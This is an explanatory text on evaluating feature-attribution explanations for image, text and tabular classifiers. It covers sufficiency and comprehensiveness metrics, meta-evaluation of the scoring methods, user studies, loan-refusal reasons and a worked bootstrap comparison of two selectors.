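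The selector and the size of the highlight should also be the same for every model. Bang and colleagues scored 195 ImageNet networks against boxes drawn by people. Average overlap ranged from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM, so changing the selector could easily affect the score more than changing the network. Even the same selector may not be fair to every network design. Plain gradients often highlighted rectangular blocks in transformers, which divide an image into square patches, and Bang and colleagues warn against comparing those scores directly with scores for older networks.

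For a fair comparison, masking should lower each model's accuracy by about the same amount, which a tester can check by hiding the same random share of each input. If one model's accuracy drops to 40% and another's stays at 80%, a difference in their sufficiency gaps may have little to do with their highlights. Hase and colleagues found that training on masked copies also changes the gap, so either all the models or none should have such training.

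When the right highlight comes from the true label, the comparison should use only examples that every model labels correctly. Suppose model A labels 95 of 100 photographs correctly and model B labels 70, and most of B's 70 show a large object in the centre. Large objects are easier to highlight, so B gets an easier test if the tester scores each model on its own correct answers. Using only the examples both models label correctly removes this advantage, but those examples may be unusually easy, so the tester should report how many there are. The tester can examine wrong predictions separately with a measure that uses the model's own label.

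Each design also needs several training runs, because a single run of each can't show whether a difference comes from the design or from chance. Bang and colleagues' three smile detectors had the same design and training data but relied on different parts of the face.

### Do more accurate models give better explanations?

It seems plausible that more accurate models would produce better explanations, because a model that uses the right evidence should make fewer mistakes. Jia and colleagues tested this with seven networks and four selectors on two datasets. One contains photographs of 200 bird species with a box around each bird. The other contains 534 photographs in which experts outlined every kahikatea, a New Zealand conifer. Jia and colleagues measured explanation quality by AUC and correlated it with accuracy across the seven networks.

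The correlations were between 0.52 and 0.75 for birds and between 0.67 and 0.79 for trees. Jia and colleagues call this strong support for the claim, but each correlation is based on only seven networks. With so few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant, and only one of the eight does.

The result for birds also depends almost entirely on AlexNet, the oldest network, which had by far the lowest accuracy (49.5%) and poor explanations. Recalculating the four correlations from the published figures without AlexNet gives −0.03, 0.13, −0.52 and 0.15. For trees, the correlations remain strong without AlexNet, at 0.67 to 0.74. But the tree test set had only 108 photographs, and the best and worst of the seven networks differed by six correct answers.

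Inception-V3 was narrowly the most accurate network on birds, but ResNet-50 had better explanations with all four selectors. Bang and colleagues' larger comparison also included accurate networks whose highlights matched human boxes poorly and less accurate networks whose highlights matched them well. They found no correlation between how well a network's highlights matched human boxes and how well the network adapted to a new set of images.

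The evidence supports the weaker claim that a network which has barely learned the task is likely to have poor explanations. A tester comparing networks of similar accuracy has to measure their explanations directly.

### Do better scores help people?

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested whether measures such as overlap predict how useful a highlight is to people. They showed 320 members of the public photographs with a network's label and its confidence, and asked them to decide whether each label was right. Most participants also saw a heat map or three similar training images. Some photographs were ordinary, and others had small changes designed to fool the network.

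| What people saw besides the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heat map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heat map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heat map of the most eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The heat maps hardly helped on ImageNet. A map of the most eye-catching object, which used no information about the classifier, did about as well as Grad-CAM. Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small area that keeps the network's confidence high, made people less accurate on dog breeds.

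The researchers then correlated people's accuracy on each photograph with three automatic scores: pointing accuracy, overlap with a human-drawn box, and whether that overlap exceeded 0.5. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22. For Grad-CAM on dogs and for Extremal Perturbation on both datasets, they were negligible, between −0.12 and 0.07.

These correlations probably understate the relationship, because as few as two people judged some combinations of photograph and heat map, which makes the accuracy figures for individual photographs very noisy. The calculation included only photographs that the network had labelled correctly, so it can't show whether better-placed highlights help people notice mistakes. People could also see the whole photograph, so the study measured how much a heat map helps them check a label, not whether they could name the object from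 the highlighted area alone.

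## Checking whether the judge itself can be trusted

A judge is a measuring instrument, so its scores should be *reliable*, meaning that they hardly change when nothing relevant has changed, and *valid*, meaning that they measure what they are supposed to measure. Validity is hard to establish because nobody knows the correct explanation for most neural networks' decisions. But as Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues point out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), a score can't be valid unless it is reliable, so a failed reliability test is enough to discredit it.

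A judge should pass four checks:

- On data where the tester can calculate the exact probabilities, it outputs those probabilities.
- It gives real highlights better scores than random ones.
- It gives a deliberately damaged highlight a worse score than the original.
- It ranks selectors in the same order after retraining from a new random seed, or with a different network design.

### Comparing the judge with known probabilities

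The three-coin example from the section on EVAL-X, in which coin c determines whether a or b matters, is a good first check. Each coin can be heads, tails or hidden, so the judge has only 27 possible inputs, and the tester can work out the right output for each. If the judge outputs 0.9 instead of the correct 0.7 when given only a, it has probably learned from a selector's highlights.

An exact calculation is rarely possible with real data. Jethani and colleagues instead trained a separate model on each subset of features, treated those models as the ground truth, and found that EVAL-X gave similar evaluations. Eleven features have 2,048 subsets, but 784 pixels have far too many to train a model on each. A tester working with images can still train separate models for a few fixed masks about as large as the highlights.

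*A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) applied the same idea to metrics that don't use a separate judge. It used decision trees, whose reasoning can be read directly, so the correct explanation was known and should have received a top score. The four metrics it tested did not reliably give it one, and the study concluded that they weren't ready for real use.

### Real highlights against random ones

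Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, measured how often a score favours a real explanation over random word weights. They call this *diagnosticity*:

diagnosticity = P(the score ranks u above v | u is more faithful than v)

The experiment used 8,000 pairs for each of three text datasets and two classifiers. In each pair, u came from LIME or another established selector, and v gave each word a random weight. The table shows averages over the datasets, and its last column gives the number of classifier runs needed per text.

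| Score | BERT | Simpler network | Runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Does confidence rise as more important words are added? | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Do the weights match the effect of removing each word? | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| How many words must go before the label changes? | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Does removing the top word change the label? | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

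Most of the many failures in the last row are ties. Removing one word seldom changes the label, so the real and random explanations usually get the same score. Chan and colleagues recommend sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which did well and took little computation.

Even so, random weights scored at least as well on sufficiency in about a quarter of cases, so a single highlight's score is weak evidence. Averages over many texts are more dependable. If each comparison had a 74% chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority result across 25 texts would be right about 99% of the time.

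The selector may also cause some of the errors. Chan and colleagues assume that an established selector nearly always beats random weights. They prove that if this holds for 95% of pairs, for example, the estimate is off by less than five points. But nobody knows the true share, and on e-SNLI, attention was worse than random at finding sufficient words.

Small changes to the formulas also matter. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports a diagnosticity of 0.394 for normalised comprehensiveness and 0.349 for normalised sufficiency, both below the 0.5 expected from a coin toss. Ties may partly explain these low scores if the normalisation sets negative gaps to zero, as Carton and colleagues' version does. "Soft" versions, which use the size of each word's weight as well as its rank, scored 0.529 for comprehensiveness and 0.462 for sufficiency.

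*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends the test to written explanations and relies less on the assumption that one explanation is better. It edits language models so that the tester knows which reason led to an answer. If a model answers that Rihanna is not a researcher because it has learned that she is a singer, an explanation that mentions her singing should score higher than one about her album sales.

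### Damaging an explanation on purpose

A tester can also create a pair of explanations with a known order by making a worse version of one, as Zheng and colleagues did to check F-Fidelity. Selbæk and Hammer did the same with explanations of models for tabular data in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026).

They began with a new score. If an explanation correctly describes each feature's effect, adding up the effects should roughly reproduce the model's prediction:

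rebuilt prediction = constant + effect of feature 1 + effect of feature 2 + …

The score is R², calculated on new data. It is 1 if the rebuilt predictions match the model's exactly and 0 if they do no better than always guessing the model's average prediction. The constant is the only fitted part of the formula, so a powerful student model can't make up for a poor explanation.

Selbæk and Hammer first checked that the score depended on the explanation. On 13 real datasets, SHAP explanations scored 0.798. After they shuffled each feature's effects among its values, so that the effect of a high income might be assigned to a low income, the score fell to −0.416.

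A reasonable-looking score can fail this check. For example, a tester might predict a new case by averaging the SHAP totals of similar cases. The SHAP values for a case always add up to the model's output for that case minus its average output. The individual values therefore don't affect the prediction, and invented values with the same totals would score just as well.

They then tested six scores on explanations with increasing amounts of damage. The table shows how often each score was higher for the intact explanation than for the damaged one, where chance is 50%.

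| Score | What it measures | Mild noise | Heavy noise | Shuffled effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Whether a group of features' total weight tracks the effect of hiding them | 94.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Rebuilt predictions | How well the summed effects reproduce the model | 93.2% | 98.1% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | How much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly | 95.7% | 96.1% | 95.6% |
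| Infidelity | Error in predicting the output's response to small input changes from the weights | 75.7% | 96.2% | 34.7% |
| Sparseness | How far the weight is concentrated on a few features | 36.8% | 36.4% | 29.1% |
| Complexity | How widely the weight is spread, where less is better | 34.1% | 33.8% | 28.3% |

Infidelity usually gave the shuffled explanation a better score than the real one. Selbæk and Hammer say this is because infidelity depends mostly on the sizes of the effects, which shuffling doesn't change. Sparseness and complexity scores were better for the damaged explanation at every level, because noise tends to inflate a few features and concentrate the weight on them. Neither metric is meant to measure faithfulness, but many benchmarks report them next to metrics that are, and readers may assume that a better score means a better explanation.

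Faithfulness correlation did slightly better than the new score, though the difference was too small to be conclusive (p = 0.371). The damage also affected the curves that the new score adds up, which may have helped the new score.

Passing this test shows only that a score detects the kinds of damage the test includes. Max-sensitivity did well because noise makes explanations unstable, but max-sensitivity would also give a perfect score to an explanation that never changed, however wrong it was.

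Selbæk and Hammer did not test sufficiency or comprehensiveness, but their method is easy to adapt. A tester can swap a quarter, then half, then all of the highlighted patches for others from the same image, and check that the sufficiency gap grows each time. If it doesn't, the judge may be poor or the image may contain a lot of redundant evidence, so the check needs many images.

### Does the ranking stay the same?

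Tomsett and colleagues borrowed their reliability tests from psychology, where researchers check whether different examiners give the same people similar marks. They treated each image as an examiner who ranks the selectors. They used one network, 10,000 small photographs, four selectors and an edge detector that ignores the network. Agreement between the images is

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

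This measure, called Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and about 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often require at least 0.65. The highest alpha for any score was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector.

The average scores were still precise because there were so many images. Such a test can therefore show which selector does better across a collection, but it can be nearly useless for deciding which highlight to trust on the next photograph. The scores may not be the only cause, since some selectors may really be better on some images. Tomsett and colleagues acknowledge that these causes are hard to separate.

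The choice of fill changed which selector ranked first, as Picard and colleagues later found on a larger scale. The order of removal mattered even more. When the researchers removed the *least* important pixels first, which resembles a gradual sufficiency test, the edge detector did best. It gives low importance to plain areas of colour, and replacing those with the average colour does little harm. This test removed at most 100 of 1,024 pixels, so it doesn't show what would happen if only a small highlight were kept. Still, the edge detector's result is a good reason to include a baseline that ignores the model. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) has since applied two of the reliability tests to newer scores.

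*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) introduces MetaQuantus, a tool that runs two tests. The first adds noise too weak to change the model's prediction, so the scores and rankings should stay the same. The second adds enough noise to change the prediction, so the scores should get worse. The overall result is a number from 0 to 1.

On ImageNet, pixel-flipping, a deletion test similar to comprehensiveness, scored 0.698, and faithfulness correlation scored 0.480. After weak noise was added, faithfulness correlation ranked a selector in the same position only 33% or 34% of the time, depending on whether the noise was in the image or the network. Random rankings would do equally well, since there were only three selectors. Pixel-flipping kept a selector in the same position about 71% of the time.

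Faithfulness correlation did poorly here but came first in Selbæk and Hammer's test. The two studies tested different things, and a table with a few dozen columns is very different from a photograph with tens of thousands of pixels, so a tester has to check a score on the kind of data where it will be used.

Stability alone is not enough either. Hedström and colleagues warn that reliability doesn't imply validity. The complexity metric's ranking didn't change under weak noise, yet it is one of the two metrics that consistently gave better scores to damaged explanations.

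Neither study retrained a separate judge. Hase and colleagues argued that outputs on masked inputs can depend on the random starting weights. A tester should therefore train each judge from several seeds and use at least two network designs.

### One model, three winners

Faithfulness scores can disagree even when they are measured correctly. *DocXEval* (2026), a comparison of explanation methods for documents, found that infidelity's rankings did not correlate with those of the other faithfulness scores. Shanklin and colleagues (November 2026) prove that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can each reverse another's ranking.

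Their example has four features. The next table gives the model's confidence in its label when some features are visible and the rest are blank. The original numbers have been divided by 20 to turn them into probabilities.

| Visible features | Confidence |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.00 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 0.40 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 0.85 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 0.90 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.95 |
| 1, 2 | 0.05 |
| 2, 3 | 0.35 |
| 1, 4 | 0.25 |
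| 3, 4 | 0.30 |

In each of three explanations, every feature has a weight, and the two features with the largest weights are highlighted. Infidelity here is the average squared difference between a feature's weight and the drop in confidence when only that feature is blanked out.

| Explanation | Weights for features 1 to 4 | Highlight | Infidelity (smaller is better) | Sufficiency gap (smaller is better) | Comprehensiveness (larger is better) |
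|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 1, 2 | **0** | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 2, 3 | 0.064 | **0.65** | 0.75 |
| C | 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 3, 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | **0.95** |

For B, the highlight alone gives a confidence of 0.35, so the gap is 1.00 − 0.35 = 0.65. Removing the highlight leaves features 1 and 4, which give a confidence of 0.25, so comprehensiveness is 1.00 − 0.25 = 0.75. C has a slightly worse gap but much higher comprehensiveness. A's weights are all correct, because blanking any single feature lowers confidence by exactly its weight. But A's highlight is the least sufficient and the least necessary of the three.

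Adding features to the model's input never lowers its confidence. The numbers are exact, so better judges or more data wouldn't settle the disagreement. But the gaps do show that none of the highlights is sufficient, which a ranking alone wouldn't reveal.

### The three choices behind a score

Shanklin and colleagues trace such disagreements to three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good result for each comparison, and how to combine the results. They describe eight existing scores this way, including these four:

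| Score | Comparison | Good result | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Only the highlight remains | Confidence stays high | None, as there is one comparison |
| Comprehensiveness | The highlight is gone | Confidence falls | None, as there is one comparison |
| Infidelity | The input changes at random | The weights predict the change in output | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of features are replaced | Groups with more weight cause larger falls | Correlation |

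ROAR doesn't fit this scheme because it retrains the model. One explanation for the differing scores is that a highlight could mean "these features are enough" or "the decision depends on these features", and faithfulness requires only that the intended claim be true. Which claim the tester should check depends on how the highlight will be used.

They test this on loan refusals. US lenders must give a refused applicant the "principal reasons", and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to select them. Their method takes the difference between the applicant's risk score and that of an approved reference applicant, divides it among the factors using Shapley values, and reports the factors with the largest shares.

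The notice should explain why the lender refused the loan and help the applicant qualify, which suggests fairly clearly that the reference should be someone who only just qualified. An official example in the regulations also uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo method allows such a reference, but the researchers illustrate the method with a much stronger applicant.

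The use gives less guidance on factors that work together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points to the risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 points each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and enquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

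Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case but fail in another. If either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, fixing only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues leave this question open, along with how to assess and combine the comparisons. The intended use therefore narrows the choices but doesn't settle them. A lender could try several scores and report the most flattering, so an evaluator should write down the choices before seeing any results.

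### A complete evaluation of two selectors

Suppose a wildlife survey team uses a classifier to sort photographs into four bird species. The team will archive only the highlighted tenth of each photograph as a record of the classifier's decision, and has to choose between two selectors, A and B, to do the highlighting. All the numbers below are invented.

1. **Write down the choices.** The archive will contain nothing but the highlights, so sufficiency is the right test. The score is the average sufficiency gap over all photographs.
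2. **Set aside the data.** The evaluator picks 200 photographs, 50 of each species, that played no part in training the classifier, selectors or judges. Both selectors highlight exactly 10% of each.
3. **Train two judges.** One is a convolutional network that sees hidden pixels as the average colour, and the other is a transformer that sees them as noise. Both learn to copy the classifier's outputs from randomly masked photographs, many with only about 10% visible. The evaluator trains each from three seeds and averages the three scores for each photograph.
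4. **Check the judges.** On complete photographs, they agree with the classifier 97% and 96% of the time. For ten fixed masks, their probabilities differ by an average of 0.03 from those of models trained on each mask alone.
5. **Run the baselines.** These are a blank image, random patches, a central square, and A's highlights with half the patches swapped for others.

| What the judge sees | Gap, convolutional judge | Gap, transformer judge |
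|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Random patches | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Central square | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| A's highlight, half swapped | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| B's highlight | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| A's highlight | 0.12 | 0.15 |

Both judges rank the rows in the same order and score the damaged highlights worse than the originals. If either check had failed, the evaluator would have had to improve the judges before comparing the selectors.

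6. **Calculate a paired bootstrap interval.** For each photograph, the evaluator subtracts A's gap from B's, which gives 200 differences. A computer draws 200 of these at random, putting each back before the next draw, and averages them. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. With the convolutional judge, the average difference is 0.05 and the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.08. With the transformer, the average is 0.04 and the interval runs from 0.01 to 0.07.

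Pairing matters because a difficult photograph tends to widen both gaps. If the evaluator had treated the two sets of scores as unrelated, the first interval would have been −0.01 to 0.11, and the evaluator could not have concluded which selector was better.

The evaluator averages over seeds before resampling because six trained judges scoring the same 200 photographs don't provide 1,200 independent observations. Selbæk and Hammer average all results from a dataset into one value before testing for differences for the same reason. The interval doesn't cover variation between seeds, so the evaluator reports that separately. A's lead was between 0.03 and 0.06 with every judge.

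7. **Report the result.** The evaluator may write:

On 200 test photographs, with 10% of each image highlighted, selector A's sufficiency gap was smaller than selector B's by 0.05 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.08) with one judge and by 0.04 (0.01 to 0.07) with another.

The report should add that selector A had the smaller gap on only 117 of the 200 photographs, so its average lead doesn't reliably predict which selector will do better on a given photograph. If the judges had disagreed about which selector was better, the evaluator could have reported only that the test was inconclusive.
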